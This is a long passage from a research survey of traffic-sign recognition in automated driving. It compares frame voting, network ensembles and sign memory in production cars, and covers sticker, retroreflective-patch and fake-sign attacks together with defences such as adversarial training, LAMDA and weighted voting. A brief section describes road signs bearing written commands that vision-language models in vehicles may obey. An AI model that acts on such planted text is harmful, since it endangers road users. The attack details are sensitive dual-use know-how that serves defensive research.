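For rare signs, extra frames gained a single network only 0.28 percentage points, which is well within the variation between training runs. Using different networks gained nearly two points, probably because a network trained on too few examples of a sign makes the same mistake in every frame, while a network with different starting weights sometimes makes a different one. The sample is small, though, and two points correspond to only about 11 signs.

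Averaging also distorts confidence, but it understates it, whereas the product overstates it. Readings of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5 for "stop" average 0.8, even though three frames that agree are stronger evidence than one. The mean gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.21 percentage points for single frames, 2.88 for one network over 11 frames and 2.25 for DESOT. Meding and colleagues had adjusted the confidence scores only on single frames, and they suggest a further adjustment on whole sequences. The time-aware wrapper includes such an adjustment because its developers calibrate it on votes.

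DESOT was also better at detecting unfamiliar signs, which Edge-TSR often mislabeled with high confidence. Using a threshold on the spread of the output probabilities, DESOT correctly separated known from unknown signs in 91.9 percent of runs, compared with 89.5 percent for a single network. But rescaling the single network's confidence raised its result to 91.6 percent. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that ensembles remain the standard, but their lead narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated.

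### From simulated weather to real roads

Groß's team argue that their results should carry over to real images, because the simulated problems are realistic and other researchers have found similar gains from combining readings. The Zenseact recordings support this for the labels, since combining frames helped at least as much there as it did with the simulated problems. But they provide no evidence that the wrapper's estimates carry over, which depends on how well rain, dirt and haze explain the network's errors.

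Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used real driving images to test several monitors they had trained to predict from weather, time of day and image quality when a detector would miss an object. A decision tree correctly raised the alarm in 19.3 percent of images, compared with 20.2 percent for a monitor that raised alarms at random, though the tree gave slightly fewer false alarms. The team's own monitor gave far fewer false alarms but caught few of the errors. These results give some reason for caution, mainly about estimates based on conditions alone, because the monitors used single images and had no equivalent of the ratio, the most useful feature in the Fraunhofer study.

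Salvi and colleagues also had to decide how much successive frames reduce the risk of a crash. In their example, a tracker forgets a stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. The detector missed hazardous objects in about 23 percent of frames. If misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be 0.23 to the 14th power, or roughly one in a billion. The team instead assumed that every hazardous miss causes a crash. This avoids assuming independence but gives a bound of about 5 crashes per 10,000 frames, or one every three minutes at their ten frames per second. A useful estimate would require measuring how often misses occur in long runs.

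Schleiß (2025), in *Towards a Unified Uncertainty-Calculus for Environment Perception*, describes this as a general gap, since engineers can calculate the risk from failed sensors in standard redundant designs but not how different ways of combining readings affect that risk. His proposed theory keeps the expected value separate from the safe one. For example, if a sign probably reads 80 but might read 50, a car could plan for 80 while remaining able to slow to 50 in time.

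Many designers use a short vote without estimating the chance of error. The small vehicle in *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) takes a majority over five readings to stop its sign labels from flickering. The driving system in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) combines three frames for traffic lights to balance stability with a quick response. An ISO/IEC specification, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, could eventually set common requirements for estimates of error. ISO and IEC registered the project in August 2024 and are still preparing the text, with contributions from Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* project.

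### Agreement that an attacker has arranged

Neither Groß's team nor Meding's included an attacker. The calibration data contain no deliberately altered signs, so the 0.72 percent bound does not apply to such signs.

The wrapper could make an attack worse. Its most useful features measure agreement between frames, and attackers optimise their stickers to produce the same misreading from every distance. If the network reads "speed limit 45" in all ten frames of an altered stop sign, the ratio and the number of different labels are both 1. In clear weather, the tree would probably put this reading in the group with the lowest uncertainty. A planner that acts on readings with low uncertainty would then be less likely to check the map.

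A sticker designed to fool one of DESOT's five networks would probably fool the others too, because all five have the same design and are trained on the same images. If the sticker failed on the others, DESOT might do slightly better. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) extends the idea of combining networks by using a weighted vote among different models.

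## Four production cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues tested whether published sticker attacks could hide signs from four production cars. The Fraunhofer and Zenseact researchers could inspect every reading their networks made, but a production car shows only the outcome, usually on the dashboard, so Wang and colleagues judged the cars by their displays. Most of the attacks failed. One reason may be that three of the cars remember a sign after detecting it briefly, but this memory can also retain a sign that was never real.

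### Ninety drives on a car park roof

The team borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. Under an agreement with the makers, it published a list of five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), including one it did not test, so that readers could not match the results to the cars. Car 1 reads only stop signs, Car 2 reads stop signs and speed limits, and Cars 3 and 4 read only speed limits, which gave the team five functions to attack.

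The team tested RP2, SIB and FTE, the three sticker attacks that had already hidden physical signs from networks they were not designed for. Nobody had released the code, so the team rebuilt all three with advice from the attacks' designers. It computed one version of each on YOLO v5 and another on Faster R-CNN, using these networks as substitutes for the cars' unknown software. With five functions to test, this made 30 combinations, and the team tested each in three drives.

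The drives took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, at the site's limit of 5 mph. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign, too far away to detect a clean one. The signs stood at the roadside, as US traffic rules require, whereas some earlier experimenters had driven straight at their signs.

An attack succeeded if the display didn't show the correct sign when the driver needed it. For a stop sign, that meant before the car passed the sign. All three cars that read speed limits showed the new limit only when they were halfway past the sign, so the team checked the display at that moment. This measure gives one result each time a car approaches a sign, instead of one per frame, but it doesn't show whether the car would have braked.

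Every car displayed the clean signs correctly in every run. The altered signs gave these results:

| Attack | Substitute network | Hid the stop sign from Car 2 | Hid a sign from the other four functions | Average transfer rate in the original paper |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RP2 | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 | 18.9% |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 3 of 3 | 0 of 12 | 18.9% |
| SIB | YOLO v5 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 12 | 46.1% |
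| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 | 46.1% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 | 89.8% |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 | 89.8% |

Two of the 30 combinations (6.7 percent) worked, while the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6 percent. The older figure is the share of video frames in which a research network missed the sign, and the new one is the share of approaches in which a whole car failed to show it, so some of the drop would remain even if the cars used the same networks as the researchers.

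The attacks also ranked differently on the cars than on research networks. FTE had the best transfer rate between research networks and had once fooled an unnamed 2021 car, but it failed in all 30 of its drives here. RP2 worked every time on Car 2 when the team computed it on Faster R-CNN, despite having the worst transfer rate. Transfer rates between research networks are evidently a poor guide to which sticker will fool a particular car. Car 2 read the altered speed-limit signs without trouble, so its weakness was limited to one function. The team reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

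Three runs are too few to establish a failure rate for any one combination, but the 84 failures together are much stronger evidence that these stickers do not work on production cars in general. The team says it lacked the resources for the 30 or more runs per combination that a proper statistical analysis would need, and that earlier researchers had tried each attack on a car only once.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results represent at least 33.2 percent of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts all sales by the five listed brands, but the team tested only four of those brands, with one model from each. A brand can use different cameras and software in different models.

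### A sign that is no longer there

The team ran a separate experiment with clean signs to test whether the cars store them. It parked a car, displayed a sign at the roadside ahead for one or three seconds, hid the sign and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then it drove the car past the spot.

Cars 2, 3 and 4 remembered the sign in every run, even after a one-second look and a one-minute wait. Car 2 kept the stop sign on its display until it had passed the spot where the sign had stood, then cleared it. Speed limits appeared on the display as the cars passed the place where the sign had been. The cars must have stored the sign's location to do this, so a simple timer can't explain it. Wang and colleagues contrast this spatial memorization with ordinary tracking, which typically drops an object within three seconds. Car 1 forgot the stop sign in every run, including those with the shortest wait.

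This memory is much stronger than a vote or a label lock. The parked car still had the roadside in view, so at 30 frames per second a one-minute wait adds 1,800 frames with no sign in them. A majority vote would have dropped the sign almost at once, but these cars kept it until they had driven past its location.

The design makes sense for ordinary driving. A stop sign still applies if a lorry blocks the view of it after the car has read it, and a car in a queue may wait a minute before reaching the line.

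The longest wait in the experiment was 60 seconds, so nobody knows whether the memory ever expires. The shortest look was one second, so the cars may need much less time than that to store a sign. The minimum time they need greatly affects how well memory protects against stickers.

### Measuring success over a whole approach

Under a majority vote, an attack has to succeed in most frames to either hide or fake a sign. If the car remembers signs, a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach, because detecting the real sign once is enough for the car to store it. A fake sign is also stored after one detection, so a faking attack has to work only once. Wang and colleagues give the example of a pattern that never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second. Its average success per frame is 50 percent, but it would hide a sign in 0 percent of approaches and fake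 one in 100 percent.

To generalise this, let t be the shortest time for which the camera must see a sign before the car stores it, and v the car's speed. The car travels a distance v·t in that time, so an approach of length d contains

m = d / (v·t)

segments, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. Let fⱼ be the attack's success rate in segment j. To hide a sign, the attack has to succeed in every segment, so the team multiplies the rates:

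SysHA = f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

A fake sign goes unnoticed only if the attack fails in every segment, and the chance of failing in segment j is 1 − fⱼ. The success rate for an appearing attack is therefore

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₘ)

With five segments and a success rate of 50 percent in each, SysHA is 0.5⁵, or 3 percent, and SysAA is 97 percent. The two attacks would score the same on the per-frame measure. If both attacks have the same segment rates, hiding a sign is never easier than making a false one appear, because SysHA is at most the lowest segment rate and SysAA is at least the highest.

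The team then recalculated the results of earlier research. The average success rate of white-box hiding attacks fell from about 56 percent per frame to about 7 percent per approach, and the recalculated average for transferred hiding attacks was about 13 percent. In one case, a design improvement that had added more than 20 percentage points per frame added only one point per approach. The team calculated these figures from frame counts and did not check them by driving a car.

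### The RP2 stickers at 30 mph

One row of the white-box results shows how the calculation works. The frame counts come from *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers. They filmed a printed RP2 stop sign from 45 metres down to 4 metres and ran YOLO v2 on the recordings. They also filmed a clean sign.

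At 30 mph, a car travels 13.4 metres per second. If it needs one second to store a sign, a segment is 13.4 metres long. A 5-metre stretch of road is then 0.37 of a segment, and the product includes the stretch's success rate, f, raised to the power 0.37. If the car needs only 0.2 seconds, a segment is 2.7 metres long and the exponent is 1.86.

| Distance to sign | Frames missing the clean sign | Frames missing the altered sign | Factor for t = 1 s | Factor for t = 0.2 s |
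|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Over 25 m | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% | 0.59 | 0.069 |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% | 0.42 | 0.014 |
| Under 5 m | 0% | 41.8% | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| **Whole approach (SysHA)** | | | **about 15%** | **about 0.01%** |

The sticker's average success rate per frame was 71.2 percent. Over a whole approach, its success rate falls to about 15 percent if the car needs a second to store the sign and about 0.01 percent if it needs a fifth of a second. The second figure is lower because a car that stores signs faster gives the sticker more separate chances to fail. The calculation counts the nearest stretch as 5 metres, although the team filmed only the first metre of it. Counting just that metre raises the figures to 20 percent and 0.03 percent.

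The clean-sign column shows that most of the stickers' 71.2 percent "success" came from the short range of an old detector. Beyond 20 metres, YOLO v2 never detected the clean sign either, and between 10 and 20 metres it missed the altered sign slightly less often than the clean one. The stickers caused additional misses only in the last 10 metres. This distorts SysHA less, because the stretches with the lowest rates affect its product most, but SysHA doesn't correct for what the detector would have missed anyway either.

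Speed enters the formula in the same way as the storing time. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, the speed of the car park tests, and less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. With a storing time of one second, slowing from 30 mph to 5 mph reduces SysHA for the RP2 row from 15 percent to about 0.001 percent. If the formula is roughly right, driving slowly made the production cars look more resistant than they would be on a street.

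### One sticker in every segment

Multiplying the rates treats the segments as independent, but the same sticker affects them all, and Groß's team found that errors tend to repeat even without an attacker.

At the opposite extreme, a single circumstance, such as the angle of the sun, decides the outcome for the whole approach. Hiding then succeeds as often as it does in the segment where it succeeds least often. With five segments at 50 percent, hiding and faking both succeed 50 percent of the time, so the asymmetry between them disappears. For the RP2 row with a storing time of 0.2 seconds, hiding succeeds 10 percent of the time instead of 0.01 percent. The true values probably lie between the extremes, but nobody has measured where.

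If Car 2's storing time is one second, an approach at 5 mph contains about 22 segments. Three successes in three runs imply a success rate of at least 37 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If the outcomes in each segment were independent, a sticker would have to succeed in about 96 percent of attempts in every segment to reach that rate. It seems more likely that these two stickers made Car 2's network miss the sign at practically every distance, while the others hardly affected it. That explanation is also consistent with the results for all 30 combinations, each of which either always worked or never did.

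The formula also treats the share of frames in which an attack works as the chance that it works for a whole segment. Whether this is reasonable depends on how many detections a car needs before it stores a sign, which the makers don't publish. Suppose a sticker hides the sign in 90 percent of frames, independently, and a segment has 30 frames. If the car stores the sign after a single detection, the attack works for the whole segment only 4 percent of the time. If the car needs detections in half of the frames, the attack almost always works. SysHA is 90 percent in both cases.

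The absolute numbers are therefore rough. It is more certain that hiding a real sign from the car will be harder than making it register a false one, because the car stores a sign after a brief look and keeps it. The exception is if an attack's success is perfectly correlated throughout the approach.

### A stop sign detected too late

SysHA counts a hiding attack as a failure if the car detects the sign at any point before passing it. That suits a speed limit but not a stop sign, because a car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop even when braking hard at 6 metres per second squared.

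Counting only the stretches beyond 15 metres raises SysHA for the RP2 row from 15 to 85 percent with a storing time of one second, and from 0.01 to 45 percent with 0.2 seconds. The same calculation for the clean sign gives 87 and 50 percent, so a car relying on YOLO v2 would run the stop sign about as often without the stickers.

Wang, Luo and colleagues had studied the braking problem in a driving simulator. They fed the detection rates from their recordings into a simulated car with a tracker, Baidu's route planner and brake-control software. In ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, none of the published attacks made the car run a stop sign that it would otherwise have obeyed, although the attacks hid the sign in about 45 percent of frames on average. With the SIB sticker, for example, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4 percent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker had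 registered the sign before the car needed to start braking.

The team then redesigned the stickers around the parts of the approach that matter, in a method it calls SysAdv. One change concerns how often a pattern practises at each size. A sign at distance D appears s = k/D pixels wide, where k depends on the sign and the lens. If the car starts at distance D₀ and its camera takes η frames per second, the number of frames taken by the time the sign has reached width s is

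N(s) = (D₀ − k/s) · η/v, and so dN/ds = η·k / (v·s²).

The camera therefore sees the sign at around 50 pixels wide four times as often as at around 100. Earlier attackers had sampled all sizes equally, which put too much effort into close views. The other change leaves out distances at which the car can no longer stop or the detector would miss a clean sign anyway.

Together, the changes raised the share of runs in which the car ran the stop sign from zero to about 70 percent on average, but the results varied a lot. An FTE sticker redesigned for YOLO v5 succeeded in every run at 35 mph and in 80 percent of runs at 30 mph. At 25 mph it succeeded in only 10 percent, and only after a further modification. A slower car can stop in a shorter distance, so the sticker has to keep hiding the sign at closer range, where hiding it is hardest.

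This sticker also shows a limit of SysHA. It never hid the sign from the detector between 5 and 10 metres, so its SysHA is zero. But the simulated car still ran the stop sign every time at 35 mph, because it was already too close to stop when the detector recognised the sign.

The redesigned attack also worked against trackers that keep a sign for longer without detecting it. Across six combinations of tracker settings and braking strength, it made the car run the sign in 98 percent of runs on average, compared with 18 percent for the original attack. One of those combinations kept a sign through 40 frames without a detection, but a tracker with that limit is far easier to defeat than a memory that lasts a minute. Against Cars 2 to 4, a sticker would have to work from the moment the sign first becomes readable.

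In one respect, the simulator probably made hiding a sign look harder than it is. It removed detections at random at the measured rate, so if real misses cluster, it produced too few of the long runs of misses that make a tracker forget a sign.

### How much of the resistance comes from memory

Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization one potential major factor in the attacks' low success rate. But Car 1, which had no such memory, resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while Car 2, the only car that failed, had it. Four cars are too few to prove much, but one would expect the opposite result if memory were the main protection.

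Poor transfer between models is the obvious alternative explanation. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested SIB's fake stop sign digitally on eight detectors. It fooled YOLO v3, the detector it was designed for, 98.6 percent of the time, and the other seven about 5 percent of the time on average. This was an appearing attack, and hiding attacks may transfer better. But a sticker that hardly affects a car's network would fail whether or not the car remembers signs.

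One could separate the two explanations by covering the altered sign until the car is close and then uncovering it. If the car misses the altered sign but displays a clean one uncovered the same way, it must have been relying on a detection made from farther away. If it reads the altered sign, the sticker never worked on its network.

A later test shows that production cars do not resist hiding attacks in general. In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) stuck patches of retroreflective sheeting on signs. Like road signs themselves, this material sends light back toward its source. By day, a white patch on a white part of the sign is hard to notice. At night, an approaching car's headlights make the patch shine, which changes the sign's appearance much more for that car's camera than for people standing elsewhere. The team searched for the best patch positions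 and sizes with a simulation based on measurements of four commercial materials. The smallest patches covered about 6 percent of the sign's area, or 45 square inches on an ordinary American speed-limit sign. That much material costs between 2 and 21 dollars at the prices the team lists.

The patches worked in 60 percent of tests on a 2024 Toyota Yaris and 75 percent on a 2024 Nissan E-Note. The car park tests included other models from both makers, and no attack on a speed-limit sign worked there. The difference may be due as much to the darkness as to the patches. Memory helps against a sticker when the car sees the sign clearly before the sticker takes effect. On an unlit road, the camera needs the headlights to see the sign, but the same light triggers the attack, so the car may never see the sign clearly. As a defence, Tsuruoka and colleagues propose polarising filters on the headlights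 and the camera, which stopped at least 75 percent of attacks that used the traffic-sign grades of sheeting. Carmakers would have to fit both filters.

### False signs that stay in memory

The drives on the car park roof tested only hiding attacks. When UC Irvine (2025), the university behind the tests, announced the results, lead researcher Ningfei Wang said that memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". For the cars, the evidence for this claim comes from the formula and the memory experiment, and the experiment supports it fairly directly. When the team showed Car 2 a stop sign for one second and then removed it, the car kept displaying the sign for up to a minute, until it had passed the spot. An attacker could do the same with a real stop sign and no knowledge of neural networks.

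Ma and colleagues, including Wang and his supervisor, Qi Alfred Chen, tested disguised fake signs on two production cars. Their attack, DiffSign, uses an image generator to produce a picture that a sign detector classifies as a sign but that looks to people like a logo or street art. In a survey of 121 people, 21 percent took the pictures for real signs, while 90 percent took genuine signs for real ones. The team drove each car past the picture ten times per scenario, with the picture straight ahead or off to the side, and made sure that the car's memory was clear before every run. One car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a children-crossing sign. The overall success rate was 97 percent.

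This result and the 6.7 percent for hiding show the asymmetry that SysHA and SysAA predict. But much of the attack's success on the cars may come from better transfer, since DiffSign averaged 82.7 percent in the digital test on eight detectors and SIB's fake averaged 17.0 percent. The team did not measure how the cars would have reacted without memory. It found that fake stop signs worked less well at night, at 47.8 percent per frame, and argues that memory could turn this into 100 percent for a whole approach. That prediction uses the same reasoning as SysAA, and the tests on production cars don't check it because they took place in sunshine.

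A car that displays a fake stop sign may not stop for it. In a driving simulator, DiffSign made the car stop in all ten runs, while SIB's fake and two versions of another attack never did. When filmed on a real road, SIB's fake worked only from about 15 metres. Ma and colleagues attribute its failure in the simulator to this short range, which left the car too little time to react. So a brief success is enough only if it comes before the car reaches its braking distance, whether the attack fakes a stop sign or hides a real one.

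Even frequent detections may not make a car stop. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians wore T-shirts printed with patterns that a detector classifies as a stop sign, and walked close together so that the patterns reinforced each other. In several tests the detector reported a stop sign in a large share of cases, but the vehicle drove on. The study leaves open why this happened. SysAA would have predicted a stop, which is another reason to treat it as a measure of what a car remembers rather than how it drives.

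Memory can also preserve false signs when there is no attacker. When Lazar and colleagues made their tracker fill the gaps between detections, it found more of the real signs, 72 percent in all, but it also turned some brief noise into lasting signs, and precision fell slightly. Their tracker bridges only short gaps, so these errors can affect a car for longer if it keeps each sign in memory until it has driven past.

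A designer can trade protection against hiding attacks for protection against fake signs by changing how long the car must see a sign before storing it. For a 50-metre approach at 30 mph and an attack with a 50 percent chance of success in each segment, the two formulas imply that raising this time from one second to three lowers the success rate of a fake sign from 92 to 58 percent but raises that of a hiding attack from 8 to 42 percent. The car also travels 40 metres in those three seconds before it accepts a real sign.

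Another option is to let the car delete a stored sign if it has a clear view of the spot and repeatedly detects no sign there. This would have cleared the removed signs in the memory experiment within seconds. But a hiding attack with a sticker that works only at close range could then make the car delete a sign it had read correctly from farther away.

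## Hardened classifiers, redundant models and formal proofs

Votes, label locks and memory can only use the network's readings. If a sticker causes the same misreading in most frames, the car needs a network that reads the sign correctly despite the sticker. Developers can train the network to resist altered signs, or run several different networks side by side. They can also use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a given set of changes cannot alter the network's output.

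### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, the software attacks the network while the network is still learning. At each step, it alters the training pictures to cause as large an error as possible, then adjusts the network to label the altered pictures correctly. The developer is looking for the parameters θ that minimise

E[ max J(θ, x + η, y) ], with the maximum taken over all η with ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε.

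Nobody can calculate this maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow's team proposed, needs the least computation because it takes only one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a pixel value leaves the permitted range, PGD moves it back to the nearest limit. With ten steps, the network processes each training picture about 11 times instead of once.

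Adversarial training also tends to make the network less accurate on unaltered signs. Suppose a linear classifier uses a pixel whose value is on average 1/255 higher on stop signs than on speed-limit signs. Ordinary training gives this pixel a small weight, and thousands of such pixels together can identify the sign reliably. But an attacker who may change every value by 2/255 can reverse the difference. The pixel then points to the wrong sign on average, so adversarial training pushes its weight towards zero, and the classifier loses evidence that was useful on unaltered signs.

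Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for certified training, a stricter method that prepares a network so that a verifier can later prove its answers. They used the same network design at two levels of robustness to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as trucks and birds. The network labelled 83.5 percent of unaltered photographs correctly when trained to withstand changes of 2/255, but only 57.2 percent when trained to withstand 8/255. Road signs are easier to tell apart than these photographs, so a sign classifier would probably lose less accuracy.

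Adversarial training mainly protects a network against the kind of change it was trained on. A network trained on faint changes to every pixel may still misread a sign with a black sticker on it. The developer can train on stickers instead, but has to guess what the attacker's stickers will look like.

### Learning from descriptions of signs

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) noticed that vision-language models, which process images and text together, cope well with altered signs. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, they propose LAMDA (Language-Anchored Model for Direction Alignment), which needs no altered pictures and is meant to pass some of this resistance on to a network small enough to run in real time.

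Before training, a vision-language model called NVILA describes each picture of a sign in a sentence, such as "White sign, red border, number 50". A text encoder turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Averaging the vectors within each class of sign gives one description vector, d, per class. Encoding the class names, such as "speed limit 50", gives a second set of vectors, n.

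During training, a small add-on converts the network's internal features for a picture into a vector t of the same kind. The alignment loss compares t with the descriptions:

L_align = −ln[ exp(t·d_y / τ) / Σ exp(t·d_c / τ) ], summed over all classes c.

Here y is the correct class, and the constant τ sets how sensitive the loss is to small differences. The loss falls as t moves towards the correct description and away from the others.

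The prototype loss compares the network's ordinary class scores with soft targets that depend on how similar the class names are:

q_c = 1 / (1 + exp(−n_y·n_c / τₚ)),

where τₚ is another constant. For a picture of a 50 sign, "speed limit 50" has the highest target, "speed limit 60" a slightly lower one and "pedestrian crossing" probably a much lower one. The total loss is

L = L_CE + λ·L_align + μ·L_proto,

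where L_CE is the usual classification loss. The team set both weights, λ and μ, to 1 for its main results. After training, the developer discards the add-on and the text vectors, so the finished network is as fast as an ordinary one.

### Ten methods against shadows, light and stickers

The team trained networks of four designs on German and American signs and tested them against artificial shadows, patches of light and RP2 stickers. They compared LAMDA with nine common defences. The table shows the results for one network, ResNet-18, on German signs. The first row gives accuracy in percent, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

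| Method | Unaltered | Light | Shadow | RP2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 96.0 | 75.8 | 61.4 | 50.4 |
| LAMDA | +4.0 | +3.6 | +12.5 | +4.4 |
| Label smoothing | +0.2 | −3.7 | −3.7 | −2.7 |
| Added blur and noise | −3.2 | −7.1 | −12.6 | −6.1 |
| Dropout | −2.2 | −1.1 | −8.3 | −7.3 |
| JPEG compression | −1.8 | −4.6 | −11.8 | +8.7 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −4.7 |
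| Median filter | −4.8 | −7.5 | −12.8 | −5.8 |
| Random resizing and padding | −22.0 | −8.3 | −29.4 | +0.7 |
| Histogram equalisation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Randomised smoothing | −3.7 | −6.8 | −11.7 | +0.4 |

LAMDA was the only method that raised accuracy in all 24 combinations of attack, network and dataset. It also raised accuracy on unaltered signs in seven of eight cases, and lowered it by 0.2 points in the other. Some other methods did better against a single attack. For example, JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, helped ResNet-18 twice as much as LAMDA did against stickers, but made it much worse at recognizing signs in shadow.

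The content of the descriptions seems to matter, since replacing them with irrelevant text left accuracy on shadowed signs 6.4 points below that of ordinary training. The alignment loss alone raised accuracy on these signs by 3.0 points and the prototype loss alone by 4.9, while the two together raised it by 12.5. Doubling the weights of both losses lowered accuracy on unaltered signs by 1.9 points, so the method needs careful tuning.

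Even with LAMDA, the four networks misread between 31 and 45 percent of the German signs with RP2 stickers. On unaltered German signs, all four reached a surprisingly high accuracy of 99.99 percent, compared with 99.71 percent for the later network in the benchmark's own list of results. The test may have been easier than the official one, for example because pictures of the same physical sign were in both the training and test data.

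The main weakness of the evidence is the choice of attacker. MohajerAnsari and colleagues used only transfer attacks, computing every altered picture on two other networks and reusing it against the defended one. They left tests against attackers with direct access to the defended network for future work. Such an attacker could calculate gradients as usual, because the finished network is an ordinary classifier. The team also left out adversarial training, the best-known rival to LAMDA, because every method in the comparison had to train on unaltered signs only. The results therefore do not show whether LAMDA is better than adversarial training.

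In a small physical test, the team stuck two printed bars on a "speed limit 35" sign, covering about 19 percent of it, and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. The four networks read it correctly in 6 of 16 cases after ordinary training and in 12 with LAMDA. Going from under half to over half would matter a great deal to a car that decides by majority vote over frames. But the test used only four photographs of one sign, all taken within 4.58 metres, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second.

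The prototype loss may also encourage dangerous mistakes. The names "speed limit 30" and "speed limit 80" differ by one digit, so the text encoder probably gives them similar vectors, and the network then learns from the loss to give the two signs similar scores. The team reports overall accuracy but not which signs the networks still confused, so its results don't show whether this happened.

### Signs that give orders

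Using language to protect a sign reader may seem to expose it to a different attack. Some experimental vehicles and robots let a vision-language model decide what to do next, so an attacker can put up a board with a written command, such as "turn left". Studies of these signs, such as CHAI (command hijacking against embodied AI), report that the models may obey the text. Voting over frames offers little protection because the words stay legible throughout the approach.

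LAMDA avoids this problem because the finished network contains no language model. It can only choose among the sign classes it has learned, 43 for the German data and 16 for the American. It might mistake a board with "turn left" on it for a real sign, but that would be an ordinary misclassification. Text could still do some harm during training, because NVILA is prompted to mention any words on a sign, and someone who added doctored pictures to the training data could distort its descriptions. Averaging over many descriptions would limit the effect.

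A car that runs a vision-language model to interpret the road does not get this protection, even if its separate sign classifier was trained with LAMDA.

### Three networks with unequal votes

Engineers have long guarded against software faults by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida apply this idea to three networks of different designs (AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0). Networks whose mistakes are less dangerous get more weight in the vote.

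The team rated every possible confusion between two signs as harmless, minor or severe, and gave these ratings scores of 0, 1 and 10. A network's risk score is

R = Σ Sᵢⱼ·Pᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of different signs i and j,

where Sᵢⱼ is the score for reading sign i as sign j, and Pᵢⱼ is the share of all test images in which the network does so. Each network's weight is proportional to 1/R. AlexNet got a weight of 0.126, VGG16 0.301 and EfficientNetB0 0.573.

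Reading a 30 sign as 80 is a severe confusion. If EfficientNetB0 made this mistake ten more times in the 6,315 images the team used to set the weights, its accuracy would fall by only 0.16 percentage points, but its risk score would rise from 0.019 to 0.035 and its weight would drop from 0.57 to 0.42. Ten more cases of reading a pedestrian crossing sign as a school crossing sign would leave the weight unchanged, because that confusion scores 0.

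In the method that worked best, weighted soft voting, the system multiplies each network's probabilities by its weight and adds them up. For example, suppose the camera sees a 30 sign:

| Network | Weight | Probability of 30 | Probability of 80 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 0.126 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| VGG16 | 0.301 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.573 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.53** | **0.47** |

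A simple majority would choose 80, but the weighted vote chooses 30. The danger ratings affect only the weight of each network's vote, so if the totals were 0.53 for 80 and 0.47 for 30, the system would choose 80, even though 30 would be the safer guess.

The ratings are also open to dispute. The team's table for the German signs classes mistaking a stop sign for "go right" or for a general danger warning as harmless, but a car that made either mistake might not stop.

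### When one attack fools all three

Gao and colleagues altered the test images with FGSM and PGD. In the table, strength is ε, the largest permitted change to a pixel value, and accuracy is given as a percentage.

| Images | AlexNet alone | EfficientNetB0 alone | Weighted soft vote | Severe errors by the vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unaltered | 94.28 | 98.16 | 98.35 | 14 |
| FGSM, 0.03 | 92.95 | 97.32 | 98.15 | 15 |
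| PGD, 0.03 | 46.90 | 55.47 | 62.20 | 48 |
| PGD, 0.05 | 41.62 | 51.12 | 62.17 | 48 |

The weighted soft vote lost little accuracy under FGSM, but it misread more than a third of the signs under PGD. The team rated most of these mistakes minor or harmless. A plain majority vote was almost as accurate under the weaker PGD attack, at 61.74 percent, but made 338 severe errors, compared with 48 for the weighted soft vote. This is probably in part because the majority vote used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest network, whenever all three networks disagreed. On a second dataset, of Arabic signs, the weighted soft vote was much more accurate under the same attack, at 93.07 percent.

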